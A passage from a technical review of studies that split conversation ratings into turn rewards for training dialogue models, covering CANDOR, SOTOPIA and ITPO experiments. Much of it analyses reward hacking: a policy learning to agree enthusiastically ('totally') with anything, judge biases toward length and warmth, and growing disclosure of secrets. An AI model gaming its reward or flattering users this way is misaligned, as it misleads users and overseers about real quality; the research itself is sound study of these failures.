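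| Happy faces only | 26.0 | 90.0 | 12.7 | 9.3 | 89.7 |
| GELI | 41.7 | 80.7 | 27.0 | 23.3 | 84.3 |
| LLM-GELI, text only | – | – | 23.7 | 20.0 | 91.3 |
| LLM-GELI, multimodal | – | – | 25.0 | 21.3 | 93.3 |

The RRD-trained model scored below the untrained one on all eight criteria in 2024 and all nine in 2025. In 2024, willingness to use the chatbot again fell from 28.0 to 11.3 percent. With 300 ratings per model, that drop is about five standard errors, so chance differences between raters are an unlikely explanation. On the criterion closest to the RRD-trained model's training target, raters thought that 16.3 percent of its messages would make the user feel good, compared with 26.7 percent of the untrained model's.

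The size of the decline is less certain than its direction. Raters compared messages side by side, so a model's percentage depends partly on its competition. The human speakers also scored poorly, probably because many of their replies were just "Mhm. Yeah." In 2024, the RRD-trained model roughly matched or beat the human speakers on five of the six social criteria, although its messages made sense less often.

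Results on other conversations varied more. On SODA, a collection of short dialogues written by GPT-3.5, the share of sensible messages in the 2024 ratings fell from 90 percent for the untrained model to 47 percent for the RRD-trained one. In the 2025 ratings, it fell only from 99 to 93 percent. On ESConv, a set of human emotional-support conversations, the RRD-trained model scored slightly higher than the untrained one on connection and interestingness. However, only 62 percent of its messages made sense, compared with 92 percent of the untrained model's.

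The 2025 study also doesn't seem to have repeated the RRD training. Where both papers show replies to the same history, the RRD-trained model's replies match word for word, so both groups of raters probably judged the same trained model. If so, the evidence for the decline comes from a single training run that two groups of people rated.

### What the RRD-trained model wrote

In one CANDOR conversation, a user explains that he now talks to his psychiatrist by phone because going in person seems unnecessary. The RRD-trained model begins its reply with "Absolutely, I, like, totally get it" and goes on, with many more filler words, about how important such calls are. Another user says the police are about to issue a citation because her daughter has missed online classes. The model replies, "Absolutely, I, totally, you, like, totally, agree with you, man."

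The 2025 paper includes nine of the model's replies to CANDOR conversations. Eight contain "totally" and the ninth contains "totes". Neither word appears in the replies to the same conversation histories from the untrained model, the other trained models or the human speakers. Some of the RRD-trained model's replies break off mid-sentence or add stage directions such as nervous laughter. Others repeat parts of the prompt, which described the AI as polite and kind and set a limit of under 100 words. One reply in the 2024 paper ends with "(polite and kind)".

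The habit is weaker in the six printed replies to SODA dialogues, only one of which contains "totally". This fits the smaller decline on SODA in the 2025 ratings. The printed examples may not be typical, but they are consistent enough to suggest that the model learned to agree enthusiastically with almost anything.

### Was it exploitation?

Lee and colleagues conclude that neither the rating nor the facial reactions contain enough information on their own to train a better policy. This explains why the RRD rewards didn't help, but not why they did harm. A reward that barely distinguishes between replies should leave the policy nearly unchanged. The repeated "totally" suggests that the policy learned to produce something the reward model scored highly, much as the model trained by Egashira and colleagues learned to use "Certainly" when that word earned a reward. A faulty training setup is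 a less likely cause, because the other models mostly remained fluent under the same listed settings.

The policy could have exploited errors in the RRD rewards, even though their small variation seems to leave little to gain. The rewards had a variance of 0.023, which is a standard deviation of about 0.15 rating points. The figure for GELI was 0.28. The training settings include score normalisation, which usually rescales rewards to a standard spread, so small differences could have had a large effect on the policy. They could matter even without rescaling. Both papers use gamma for the weight of the KL penalty and list a gamma of 0.05 among their settings. If that is the penalty weight, rewarding a habit by 0.15 too much eventually multiplies its odds by $e^3$, or about 20.

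The reward model might have given enthusiastic agreement high scores because it was more common in pleasant conversations. It might also have given arbitrary scores to messages unlike any in the logs. A policy can exploit either error because a frozen reward model always gives the same reply the same score.

The 2024 results list a "GELI score" alongside the human ratings, apparently the average reward that the GELI reward model gives each model's messages. It rises from 0.493 for the untrained model to 0.507 for the RRD-trained one, while every human rating falls. This is weak evidence of exploitation, because the RRD-trained model learned from a different reward model. The increase is also only about 5 percent of the standard deviation of GELI's rewards, which is within the sampling error for 300 messages.

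The figure does show a weakness in GELI. Its reward model scored the RRD-trained model's messages about as highly as the untrained model's, although people clearly preferred the untrained model's. A policy trained on GELI rewards could therefore have drifted into the RRD-trained model's style without losing reward, though this one didn't in its single run.

The RRD reward before and after training would be better evidence. Lee and colleagues plot it in an appendix but don't discuss the curve or report its values in the text, and the 2025 paper plots rewards only for its two new methods. Anyone with the models could score the untrained and RRD-trained replies with the RRD reward model. They could also count how often "totally" appears in high-rated and low-rated CANDOR conversations. Exploitation is the most likely explanation for the decline, but the published results don't establish it or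 identify the attribution error behind it.

### How well the repairs worked

Training on happy facial expressions alone didn't produce a better model overall, but combining them with the conversation rating did. In 2024, GELI, which combined the two, raised the share of messages that made raters want to use the chatbot again from 28.0 to 41.7 percent. The combination may have helped because the expressions are reactions to individual turns, whereas each rating covers a whole conversation.

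GELI didn't remove all the damage. In 2025, it lowered fluency from 92.3 to 84.3 percent and the share of sensible messages from 94.3 to 87.0 percent. One printed GELI reply is mostly "so yeah" and "um". On CANDOR, however, the models trained on o3-mini's splits stayed about as fluent and sensible as the untrained model.

Some of GELI's advantage may come from length. Its reply is longer than the untrained model's in eight of the nine printed CANDOR examples from 2025. The 2025 raters were instructed not to judge by length alone, but a longer message can still contain more that seems interesting or caring.

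Training on how people felt may have made replies less sensible in the emotional-support conversations. With the multimodal split, the share of messages that raters thought would make the user feel good rose from 17 to 36 percent, while the share that made sense fell from 92 to 77 percent. With the text-only split, these shares were 35 and 83 percent after training. Raters were still more likely to want to use either model again than the untrained one, so they seem to have valued the warmth despite the less sensible replies.

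### Why a good sum doesn't prove a good split

Both papers evaluate their reward models partly by *sum error*, the mean squared difference between a conversation's rating and the sum of its turn rewards. RRD has a sum error of 172, which means its sums typically miss the rating by about 13 points. Always guessing the average rating would miss by about 16. LLM-GELI has a sum error of 25 with text alone and 24 with the multimodal descriptions, a typical miss of about 5 points. The 2025 paper presents this lower error as evidence of better reward decomposition.

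A low sum error is weak evidence that a method scored individual turns correctly. A method that gave all 75 points to the opening "hello" and none to the other turns would have a sum error of zero. The error is especially uninformative for LLM-GELI, because its prompt tells o3-mini to make the shares add up to the rating.

The paper's formula refers to the small reward model, which never receives the rating. But predicting a person's rating to within 5 points from text alone would be remarkable when RRD missed by 13, so the 5-point figure may instead describe o3-mini's own split. The comparison is also uneven because the RRD figure is identical to the one from 2024, when the test set had 50 conversations, and the 2025 test set for the language-model splits had 40.

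The second measure, *local difference*, is the average reward for turns after which the listener looked happy minus the average for other turns. To check whether people could predict these reactions from text, Lee and colleagues had annotators read the conversation up to and including a message and judge whether it would make the listener feel good. Their average judgement was 0.607 for messages followed by a happy face and 0.520 for the others, a gap of 0.087. For text-only LLM-GELI, the gap in rewards was −0.001, so its rewards carried essentially no information about these reactions. The annotators' gap shows that the text contains some information, but it isn't an exact target for the models because their rewards are on a different scale from the annotators' judgements.

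The table compares both measures with the percentage-point change in willingness to use the model again on CANDOR, relative to the untrained model in 2025.

| Rewards | Sum error | Local difference | Change in "would use again" |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRD | 172 | 0.007 | −14.0 |
| Happy faces only | 1,546 | 0.256 | −7.0 |
| Message sentiment only | 825 | 0.010 | −5.0 |
| GELI | 177 | 0.063 | +7.0 |
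| LLM-GELI, text only | 25 | −0.001 | +3.7 |
| LLM-GELI, multimodal | 24 | 0.012 | +5.0 |

Neither measure reliably predicts whether training will improve the model. RRD and GELI have almost the same sum error, but GELI improved the model and RRD made it worse. Text-only LLM-GELI has the smallest local difference and still improved the model, while the rewards with the largest local difference made it worse. A developer who checked only these two measures would have had little warning about RRD.

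A split can depend heavily on what the labelling model receives. In one exchange, a speaker asks, "So um are you done with school? have you finished college?" The text-only split and GELI both give the question a neutral or slightly positive reward, presumably because it shows interest. The multimodal split gives it a clearly negative reward. The 2025 paper suggests that the listener's face or voice may have shown discomfort.

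The multimodal reward isn't necessarily correct. The listener might have looked uncomfortable for another reason, or the question might have led to a better conversation later. The small reward model also can't predict from the text which listeners will mind being asked. If listeners often look uneasy when someone asks about their lives, the policy could learn to ask fewer personal questions, including welcome ones.

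The 2025 researchers also had a language model split the ratings of ten conversations among their turns twice. The two splits put 89 percent of turns in the same category: positive reward, zero or negative reward, or no assigned reward. The method is therefore fairly repeatable, though not necessarily accurate.

### Missing comparisons

Neither study trained a model on the conversation rating itself, so the results can't show whether splitting the rating was better than leaving it whole. The closest method was IRCR, which splits the rating evenly among turns. Lee and colleagues fitted an IRCR reward model, but neither study reports ratings for a policy trained on it.

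The LLM-GELI results also don't show how much the ratings contributed. o3-mini may be able to identify interesting or kind messages without them, and because most ratings are high, the total it divides among turns is usually similar. A useful control would be to shuffle the ratings between conversations before o3-mini divides them. If the resulting policy did just as well, the improvement would come from o3-mini's assessment of the messages rather than from participants' ratings.

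Nobody rated a whole conversation with any of the trained models. Each model wrote one message in a conversation between two people, so the studies can't show whether a model repeats filler or whether its questions improve the conversation later. They could show a premature goodbye only if that one message happened to contain it. One printed reply may be an example. After a user comments on all the places the other speaker has lived, the model trained on message sentiment answers, "Great! It was nice talking to you!"

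Training on the whole rating would have required new conversations with the model, because the logged ratings don't apply to messages the model writes. At the average length of a CANDOR conversation, 1,000 rated conversations would take more than 500 hours of people's time, unless a user simulator replaced the people.

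## Inferred turn rewards in negotiation, persuasion and collaborative dialogue

The CANDOR studies tested single messages inside other people's conversations. Several later studies let the trained model hold whole conversations with a simulated partner and reported better results for inferred turn rewards. But language models did most of the scoring, and few of the checks could detect a policy that exploits errors in individual turn rewards.

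### How SOTOPIA-RL assigns credit

SOTOPIA is a simulated environment in which two language models play characters with private goals. In one scenario, two people are camping on a cold night with a single blanket, and one has to persuade the other to share it. When the conversation ends, GPT-4o scores each character from 0 to 10 on how well it achieved its goal. It also scores six other qualities, including the relationship between the characters and whether they kept their secrets.

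Yu and colleagues began with conversations in which GPT-4o played both characters in 100 scenarios. They had GPT-4o rate how much each message contributed to reaching the goal, improving the relationship and gaining knowledge, and averaged the three rewards. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to predict this average from only the history and the message. The policy was another copy of the same model. They trained it first to imitate the GPT-4o conversations and then on the predicted rewards with GRPO, one turn at a time, comparing 16 possible replies to each history.

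These rewards don't have to add up to the conversation score, but that makes little difference under turn-by-turn optimisation. The way Yu and colleagues normalise them could matter more. If $r_t$ is a message's attribution times the conversation score, the normalised reward is

$$\tilde{r}_t = \frac{r_t - \min_k r_k}{\max_k r_k - \min_k r_k}$$

If $k$ runs over the messages of one conversation, as the notation suggests, the conversation score cancels out. Messages with attributions of 0, 0.5 and 1 then get rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 whether the conversation scored 3 or 9. If the minimum and maximum are instead taken over the whole dataset, the score still affects the rewards.

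The attribution prompt limits one of the errors described earlier, the credit given to goodbyes. A decisive message gets 3 points, but messages sent after the character has reached its goal can get no more than 1. The relationship rating has no such rule. The prompt also has GPT-4o judge a message's effectiveness by whether the other character responds positively, which could encourage early agreement. In a support chat, a false promise would count as effective if the customer responded positively.

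### Gains over other ways of splitting the score

With GPT-4o as the partner, the trained model scored 7.17 for goal completion on the 14 hardest scenarios, compared with 6.97 for GPT-4o itself and 6.87 for the best competing training method. On the full set of 90 scenarios, it scored 8.31, below the 8.41 reported in the same paper for EPO, a rival method that uses the same base model. Yu and colleagues nevertheless describe its results on both sets as state of the art.

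They also compared several ways of labelling messages, this time with the imitation-trained model as the partner.

| Training labels | Hard scenarios | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 6.76 | 7.80 |
| Uniform credit | 5.61 | 6.76 |
| Whole score to one message | 6.64 | 7.72 |
| Shares that sum to the score | 6.74 | 7.97 |
| Separate attributions, goal only | 7.21 | 8.11 |
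| Separate attributions, three qualities | 7.81 | 8.57 |

Uniform credit made the model worse than no reinforcement learning. Here, a frozen reward model had learned the uniform labels from old GPT-4o conversations, much as in IRCR, whereas a sparse-reward run would score the new conversations that the policy produces. The result therefore doesn't test sparse reward. Careful labels beat crude ones in this pipeline, but Yu and colleagues didn't train a policy on the conversation score itself, so the result doesn't show whether splitting the score beats leaving it whole.

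The trained model got its best result, 7.81 on the hard scenarios, when GPT-4o read the whole conversation before labelling each message. It scored 6.69 when GPT-4o labelled each message without reading the rest of the conversation.

Rewarding only the relationship raised goal completion to 7.24, as much as rewarding the goal did. Friendly messages may help a character get what it wants, but GPT-4o may also give higher goal scores to friendly conversations. The automatic scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

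The results also varied a lot with small changes to the reward. Doubling the weight on one of the three qualities lowered the hard-scenario score from 7.81 to between 7.05 and 7.41. Adding believability as a fourth quality lowered it to 6.30, even though training on believability alone had raised it to 6.93. Yu and colleagues suggest that believability distracts the reward model. Chance differences between training runs could also cause changes this large, so a single run of each version is weak evidence for ranking them.

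### Did the policy exploit its rewards?

Yu and colleagues conclude that their policy did not exploit errors in its inferred turn rewards. Their main evidence is that it improved with five partners and under five judges. The table shows goal completion on the hard scenarios with each partner, as scored by GPT-4o.

| Partner | No reinforcement learning | Goal reward only | Three qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
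| Imitation-trained model | 6.76 | 7.21 | 7.75 |
| GPT-4o | 5.91 | 6.57 | 7.39 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.54 | 6.61 | 6.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.00 | 5.57 | 6.38 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.88 | 6.80 | 7.64 |

The full method improved with every partner, although by only 0.17 points with Claude. The goal-only version gained 0.45 points with the imitation-trained model but lost 0.43 with DeepSeek-V3. An improvement confined to particular partners is reward hacking by the paper's definition, so the goal-only version's gain counts as reward hacking, or nearly so if the loss is noise. The loss could be noise, since the full method scores 7.39 with GPT-4o as partner here but 7.17 in the main results.

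Changing the judge gave more reassuring results. All five judges scored the fully trained model higher than the imitation-trained one, by 0.86 to 1.49 points. GPT-4o's margin was near the middle of that range, so the policy evidently hadn't learned a quirk that only GPT-4o scores highly.

Human ratings support a smaller improvement. Four annotators scored 28 conversations per method without knowing which method had produced them.

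| Method | GPT-4o's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation and self-training | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Goal reward only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Three qualities | 7.81 | 5.89 |

GPT-4o's scores rise by 0.97 from the top row to the bottom, while the human scores rise by 0.48. Adding the relationship and knowledge rewards raises GPT-4o's scores by 0.60 but the human scores by only 0.09. Overoptimisation would produce this pattern, but 28 conversations are too few to establish it. If scores for single conversations have a standard deviation of about 2 points, the standard error of a difference between two methods is about 0.5.

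Training also lengthened the model's average message from 37 to 77 words and the average conversation from 14 to 20 turns, nearly tripling the number of words per conversation. Yu and colleagues rightly present this as evidence that the model didn't collapse into short, repetitive replies. But language-model judges often favour longer answers, so the extra length could also explain part of the higher scores. The longer conversations aren't clear evidence that the model padded them to gain reward, because turn-by-turn training doesn't reward adding turns.

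Secret-keeping got worse. On a scale where 0 means that a character revealed nothing and −10 that it leaked critical secrets, the average on the full set fell from −0.09 to −0.61, and to −1.31 with double weight on the goal. Every version trained on a single quality with separate attributions averaged −0.06 or higher. The reward didn't include secret-keeping, and characters who share more about themselves probably seem friendlier and more informative, so the combined reward may have encouraged disclosure. The average is still close to zero, but a customer-service model that learned to disclose more could do harm.

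Another result is hard to explain if the reward model simply recognises better messages. Yu and colleagues had the imitation-trained model write several candidates for each message and used each reward model to select one. The three-quality reward model raised the hard-scenario score only from 6.76 to 6.85, although training on it produced the best policy. The labels that summed to the score were best for selection, at 7.20, but training on them produced no improvement on these scenarios. Reinforcement learning can reach messages that the original model would almost never write, such as very long ones, and much of the training gain may come from these messages. The small human study leaves open whether people would also consider them better.

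### When one model labels, plays and judges

GPT-4o had five jobs in this work. It wrote the conversations that the policy imitated, scored them, divided the credit, played the partner in the main comparison and scored the final results. Suppose its score for a conversation is

$$J = Q + B$$

where $Q$ is quality that careful people would recognise and $B$ is a bonus for something else, such as length or warmth. Labels derived from $J$ reward both parts. A policy that learns to raise $B$ will then appear to improve when the same model evaluates it. Suppose training raises $Q$ by 0.4 and $B$ by 0.6. The judge will report an improvement of 1 point, and nothing in its scores will show that most of it is bonus.

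Replacing the judge removes only the part of $B$ that the new judge doesn't share. Language models learn from overlapping data and often have similar preferences, so five models can all rate an improvement as larger than people would.

Shared tastes also limit what the correlation of above 0.7 between different models' labels can show. If two models' labels for a message are

$$L_1 = C + S + E_1, \qquad L_2 = C + S + E_2$$

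where $C$ is its real contribution, $S$ an error that both models make and $E$ each model's own error, then the correlation between them, assuming these parts are independent and the two models' own errors are equally large, is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(C) + \mathrm{Var}(S)}{\mathrm{Var}(C) + \mathrm{Var}(S) + \mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

The correlation between models is 0.7 if real contributions make up 70 percent of the variance. It is also 0.7 if shared errors $S$ make up 70 percent and the labels contain no information about contributions. A policy can exploit $S$ even when all the models agree.

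Yu and colleagues also asked four people to label the messages of 20 conversations. GPT-4o's labels correlated with theirs at between 0.64 and 0.77, averaging 0.71, while the people's labels correlated with each other at 0.82 on average. GPT-4o's labels are therefore unlikely to mostly reflect errors peculiar to language models. But people can share errors too, and these four, like GPT-4o, saw only the finished transcripts.

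### Rewards from a second language model

*Implicit process rewards* avoid asking a model for attributions. Developers train a second language model to give higher probability to the messages in successful conversations, and the turn reward is how much more probable the message is under this model than under a reference model:

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

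Here $\pi_\phi$ is the second model and $\beta$ scales the result. If $\beta$ is 0.05 and a message is four times as probable under the second model as under the reference, the reward is about 0.07. The reward is negative if the message is less probable under the second model than under the reference.

The second model learns only from scores for whole conversations. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train it on pairs of conversations, $\tau^+$ with a good outcome and $\tau^-$ with a bad one, by raising the probability

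$$\sigma\Big(\sum_{t \in \tau^+} r_t - \sum_{t \in \tau^-} r_t\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. They show that this training produces a reward function for individual steps. That means the total is a sum of turn rewards, not that each turn's reward equals its contribution. As with least-squares fitting, only the totals affect the training objective, so the split depends on how the second model generalises between conversations.

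Developers update this reward model along with the policy, which should make some errors harder to exploit. If the policy uses a stock phrase in 5 percent of its messages and the reward model gives it a probability of 10 percent, the phrase earns a reward. When the reference is the latest version of the policy, that reward disappears once the policy also uses the phrase 10 percent of the time, unless new conversations have taught the reward model to favour it further. A frozen reward model would keep rewarding the phrase. But updating doesn't solve the problem of goodbyes. If the policy still says goodbye mostly after successes, each new batch of conversations again associates goodbyes with success.

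### iStar

Liu and colleagues call their method iStar. For each SOTOPIA scenario, the policy holds eight conversations, and a goal score above 6 counts as a good outcome. The reward model learns from pairs of good and bad conversations, using the previous version of the policy as its reference. Each message then gets the advantage

$$A = A^{E} + \alpha A^{S}$$

$A^E$ is the broadcast credit of ordinary GRPO. $A^S$ is the message's own inferred reward, normalised over all messages in the eight conversations. The experiments use $\alpha = 1$, so an inferred reward one standard deviation above average cancels the penalty for a conversation one standard deviation below average.

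Keeping the conversation score in the formula partly protects against errors in the inferred turn rewards. A habit that harms conversations receives a negative $A^E$ on average, which counteracts any excess reward in $A^S$. For a useless but harmless habit, $A^E$ averages zero, so the inferred reward determines whether the habit becomes more common. Liu and colleagues argue that inferred credit should depend on final success to prevent exploitation, but this formula adds the two signals, so it can still reward a message in a failed conversation.

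Unlike Yu and colleagues, they trained comparison policies on the conversation score alone. The table gives goal completion on the hard SOTOPIA scenarios, averaged over three training runs for the trained models. The outcome-only column gives results for GRPO.

| Model and partner | Untrained | Outcome only | iStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B with itself | 5.56 | 6.97 | 7.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o | 5.51 | 6.42 | 6.76 |
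| Llama 3.1 8B with itself | 5.89 | 7.92 | 8.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with GPT-4o | 5.82 | 6.68 | 7.16 |

The improvements for Llama that the paper describes as 14 and 48 percent are 0.14 and 0.48 points on a 10-point scale, or about 2 and 7 percent. Training on the conversation score alone produced most of the improvement over the untrained models. When the models talk to themselves, the additional gain from inferred turn rewards is within or close to the variation between runs. The gain is more convincing with GPT-4o as partner, especially on the full set of scenarios, where Qwen rose from 7.84 to 8.36 and Llama from 8.14 to 8.45, with standard deviations of 0.06 or less. PPO was a stronger outcome-only baseline for Qwen there, at 8.07, which reduces the gain to 0.29.

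Even with outcome-only training, the gain depended on the conversation partner. On the hard scenarios, Llama gained 2.03 points when it talked to itself and 0.86 when it talked to GPT-4o. Two copies of a trained model may have learned to accommodate each other in ways that raise the judge's scores. Any such exploit would concern the conversation score, not how it is split across turns. If the inferred rewards mainly taught the model to accommodate its own copy, one would expect them to add more in self-chat than with GPT-4o, but they added less.

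These results also allow a rough comparison of SOTOPIA-RL with a run trained only on outcome rewards. With GPT-4o as partner, SOTOPIA-RL's Qwen model scored 7.17 on the hard scenarios, while iStar's outcome-only GRPO run reached 6.42 from the same base model. But SOTOPIA-RL's model was first trained to imitate GPT-4o, which alone raised its score to 5.91, and iStar's models reasoned before each message, so the gap can't be attributed to the turn rewards.

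GPT-4o was the only judge of the final SOTOPIA conversations. It also seems to have supplied the training scores, since Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) say in the first version of the paper that it evaluates every dialogue in the environment. They trained for 800 steps without a KL penalty, which left the policy largely free to drift towards whatever GPT-4o scores highly. This affects the sparse and dense policies alike, so it casts more doubt on the size of the total improvement than on the comparison between them.

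Liu and colleagues tracked inferred rewards and outcomes together in two other tasks, online shopping and a box-pushing puzzle. The inferred rewards rose first and the outcomes followed, with no sign of divergence, and longer training remained stable. This is good evidence for those tasks because a program can check whether the model bought the right product or moved the boxes to their targets. Liu and colleagues don't plot the same comparison for negotiation, where a judge could mistake style for success.

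### ITPO

*Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies implicit rewards to more practical conversations. The simulated user is a student who reveals a maths problem in pieces, an author who wants help with a document, or a patient who describes symptoms. Conversations last at most five or six turns. The outcome measure is the correctness of the answer, the document's textual similarity to a target document (BLEU), or a diagnosis and treatment score.

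The reward model starts as a copy of the policy. After each batch of conversations, it is updated so that the logistic function of its total reward predicts the outcome. A turn's reward is the sum of the log-ratios between the reward model's probability for each word and that of a fixed reference model. Rewards for single words fluctuated during training, while the totals for turns settled quickly. However, summing could create a length bias. One hundred words that are each 1 percent more probable under the reward model than under the reference add as much reward as one word that is 2.7 times as probable, so a slight preference for a style adds more reward in a longer message. This bias is a prediction, and the maths results below show no lengthening.

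A second version, Norm-ITPO, uses the turn totals $z_k$ only to divide the outcome $R$:

$$r_k = R \cdot \frac{e^{z_k/\eta}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\eta}}$$

If three turns have totals of 1, 0 and 0, the temperature $\eta$ is 1 and the outcome is 0.8, the turns get rewards of 0.46, 0.17 and 0.17. The rewards always sum to the outcome. But the GRPO and RLOO versions compare each turn's reward with rewards at the same position in the other conversations in its group. They don't add the rewards of later turns, so the correct sum doesn't guarantee the right incentive. Every turn in a successful conversation also gets a positive reward, including one that did harm.

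Wang and colleagues ran a sparse baseline and a control that divides the outcome at random. The table shows the outcome measures for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

| Task and algorithm | Sparse | Random split | Judge's split | ITPO | Norm-ITPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, RLOO | 29.1 | 30.0 | 28.9 | 29.1 | 32.5 |
| Maths, GRPO | 26.4 | 26.6 | 30.6 | 26.4 | 31.1 |
| Documents, RLOO | 37.4 | 37.8 | 42.3 | 44.6 | 44.8 |
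| Documents, GRPO | 39.3 | 38.5 | 42.5 | 44.6 | 42.8 |
| Medical, RLOO | 65.1 | 63.2 | 66.8 | 68.4 | 69.2 |
| Medical, GRPO | 66.4 | 62.0 | 63.1 | 67.6 | 71.7 |

Norm-ITPO beat sparse reward in all six comparisons and the random split did not, so the learned split contains useful information. Splits by a language-model judge beat sparse reward in four of the six. But plain ITPO was no more accurate than sparse reward in maths.

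The paper's headline figures combine these outcomes with a penalty of about 5 points per 1,000 tokens. On maths with RLOO, Norm-ITPO improved this combined score by 34 percent, from 21.8 to 29.3. Higher accuracy accounts for 3.4 points of the increase, and the rest comes from using 620 tokens instead of 1,440. Shorter tutoring is an improvement if the student still learns what they need, but accuracy doesn't measure whether they do. In document writing, Norm-ITPO wrote more than the sparse model, at 1,040 tokens compared with 420. Since BLEU penalises texts shorter than the target, some of the higher similarity may come from length.

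Dividing a fixed outcome among turns could favour short conversations, but this alone doesn't explain the savings. A success in two turns gives each turn half the reward on average, while a success in five gives each a fifth, so a clarifying question has to raise the chance of success enough to make up for the smaller shares. The random split also divides a fixed outcome, yet its maths conversations still used 1,180 tokens.

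In one maths conversation, ITPO consistently gave its highest reward after 20 training steps to the opening turn, which resolved an ambiguity in the question. This is a counterexample to the prediction that inferred rewards will penalise clarifying questions, but the simulated users withhold details on purpose, which makes such questions unusually valuable.

Three experts also chose the best and worst turn in 32 conversations. ITPO's rewards matched 47 of these 64 choices and Norm-ITPO's matched 48, compared with 58 for Gemini 3.0 Pro and an expected 16 for random choices. The rewards clearly track something people recognise as quality. But they miss roughly a quarter of the experts' choices, and the counts don't show whether these errors follow a pattern that a policy could learn. The rewards' stability during training doesn't rule out such a pattern, because a systematic error would be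 stable too.

### How closely each study looked for exploitation

| Method | Final scoring | Sparse run | Training runs | Behaviour late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-RL | GPT-4o, four other models, small human study | No | No variation between runs given | Curve of goal scores |
| iStar | GPT-4o for dialogue | Yes | Three for the main results | Inferred rewards and outcomes, but only for shopping and puzzles |
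| ITPO | Language models with reference answers, BLEU for documents | Yes | No variation between runs given | Outcome curves, and correlation between total rewards and outcomes |

ITPO reports the most direct check for dialogue. Within groups of conversations that started from the same request, the ranking by total inferred reward continued to agree fairly well with the ranking by outcome during training, with a Kendall correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.75. Wang and colleagues would probably have noticed if the totals had stopped tracking the outcomes. However, a policy could still have learned to use phrases that received too much reward in individual turns, because errors in turn rewards can cancel out in a conversation's total.

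Sharing a judge between training and testing is less of a risk in ITPO than in the SOTOPIA studies because ITPO uses reference answers. A judge given the correct diagnosis is less likely to reward a confident tone. But ITPO still uses the same measure for the training reward and the test result, with a simulated user in both, so a habit that works only on that simulator would raise the test score.

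MAPO, a method for emotional-support dialogue from March 2026, differs from all three because it uses a judge's feedback on each turn instead of inferring turn rewards from a final score. Its policy can exploit the judge's mistakes about single messages, such as a preference for immediate comfort, but not errors in how a final score is divided among turns. Good results with MAPO would therefore support using turn rewards in general, but not inferring them from conversation scores.

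## Training methods that limit exploitation

Some training methods limit exploitation by changing how the policy uses turn rewards, and others correct the rewards. Researchers have tested most of these methods outside dialogue, or with turn rewards that didn't come from a conversation score, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well the methods work with inferred turn rewards.

### Keeping the conversation score in the objective

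Training the policy on the conversation score as well as the turn rewards penalises habits that harm conversations. But the two signals can have very different scales. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 for advantages based on the conversation score and 0.5 for those based on turn rewards. If a developer adds them and then normalises the sum, a typical turn advantage shrinks to about 0.05 and has almost no effect.

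Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL*, train a sales assistant and normalise the two advantages separately before adding them:

$$A_t = w_{\text{turn}}\,\frac{A^{\text{turn}}_t - \mu_{\text{turn}}}{\sigma_{\text{turn}}} + w_{\text{session}}\,\frac{A^{\text{session}}_t - \mu_{\text{session}}}{\sigma_{\text{session}}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation within a training batch, and both weights are 1. The method is called DuCA (dual-horizon credit assignment).

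The turn rewards are hand-written rules. A message earns up to 1 point for being close to 30 tokens long and loses 2 points if it is too repetitive or copies the company's sales script. However, the formula Yang and colleagues print penalizes only a message that does both, so a repetitive message could go unpenalized if it departed from the script. The session reward depends on whether a language-model judge predicts that the simulated customer would buy, and on violations such as false promises.

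| Training | Conversion rate | Compliance score | Repetition between turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 22.2% | 59.1 | 35.9% |
| GRPO | 22.9% | 65.4 | 15.3% |
| GDPO | 22.5% | 68.5 | 17.2% |
| DuCA | 24.4% | 66.7 | 2.7% |
| DuCA without separate normalisation | 24.1% | 64.1 | 1.7% |
| DuCA trained on single turns | 21.6% | 60.1 | 41.8% |

Separate normalisation accounts for only 0.3 points of DuCA's 1.6-point lead over GRPO in conversion, and repetition was lower without it. Training on whole conversations made a much bigger difference. GDPO also normalises its rewards separately, yet its conversion rate fell late in training. Yang and colleagues don't establish which signal causes the problem. In their derivation, the session reward outweighs the turn rewards, but they blame the turn rewards for the collapse of a baseline that adds the two.

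Separate normalisation corrects a mismatch of scale but leaves attribution errors in place. As with iStar, a harmful habit still becomes more common if its excess turn reward exceeds the amount by which it lowers the conversation score. Normalisation can make this worse, because it enlarges turn rewards that barely vary, along with their errors.

### Using dense rewards only to explore

*RSPO* (reward-swap policy optimization; Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) never uses the dense reward to score the final policy. It trains a copy of the policy on dense rewards for three steps, then has the copy attempt a batch of tasks. It discards the dense rewards for these attempts and stores the attempts labeled with their real outcomes. The original policy then trains for three steps on outcomes alone, with one-eighth of its data from the stored attempts and the rest from its own attempts. The cycle repeats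 with a new copy.

The dense rewards come from redistribution. A 3-billion-parameter language model with a small added network uses the least-squares method to learn step rewards whose sum matches the final outcome. The tasks are WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and ALFWorld, a text version of household chores. The table shows WebShop success for a 1.5-billion-parameter model over three runs.

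| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO on outcomes | 65.1% ± 5.9 |
| RSPO | 70.6% ± 4.3 |
| RSPO with the copy trained on outcomes | 64.1% ± 4.7 |
| RSPO with the policy's own past attempts | 57.0% ± 4.7 |

The third row controls for the extra work RSPO does in training a second model and generating more attempts. This work didn't help when the second model trained on outcomes. With three runs each, the 5.5-point gain over GRPO could still be chance, but RSPO beat its baseline by 1.6 to 12 points in all twelve combinations of model size, algorithm and task.

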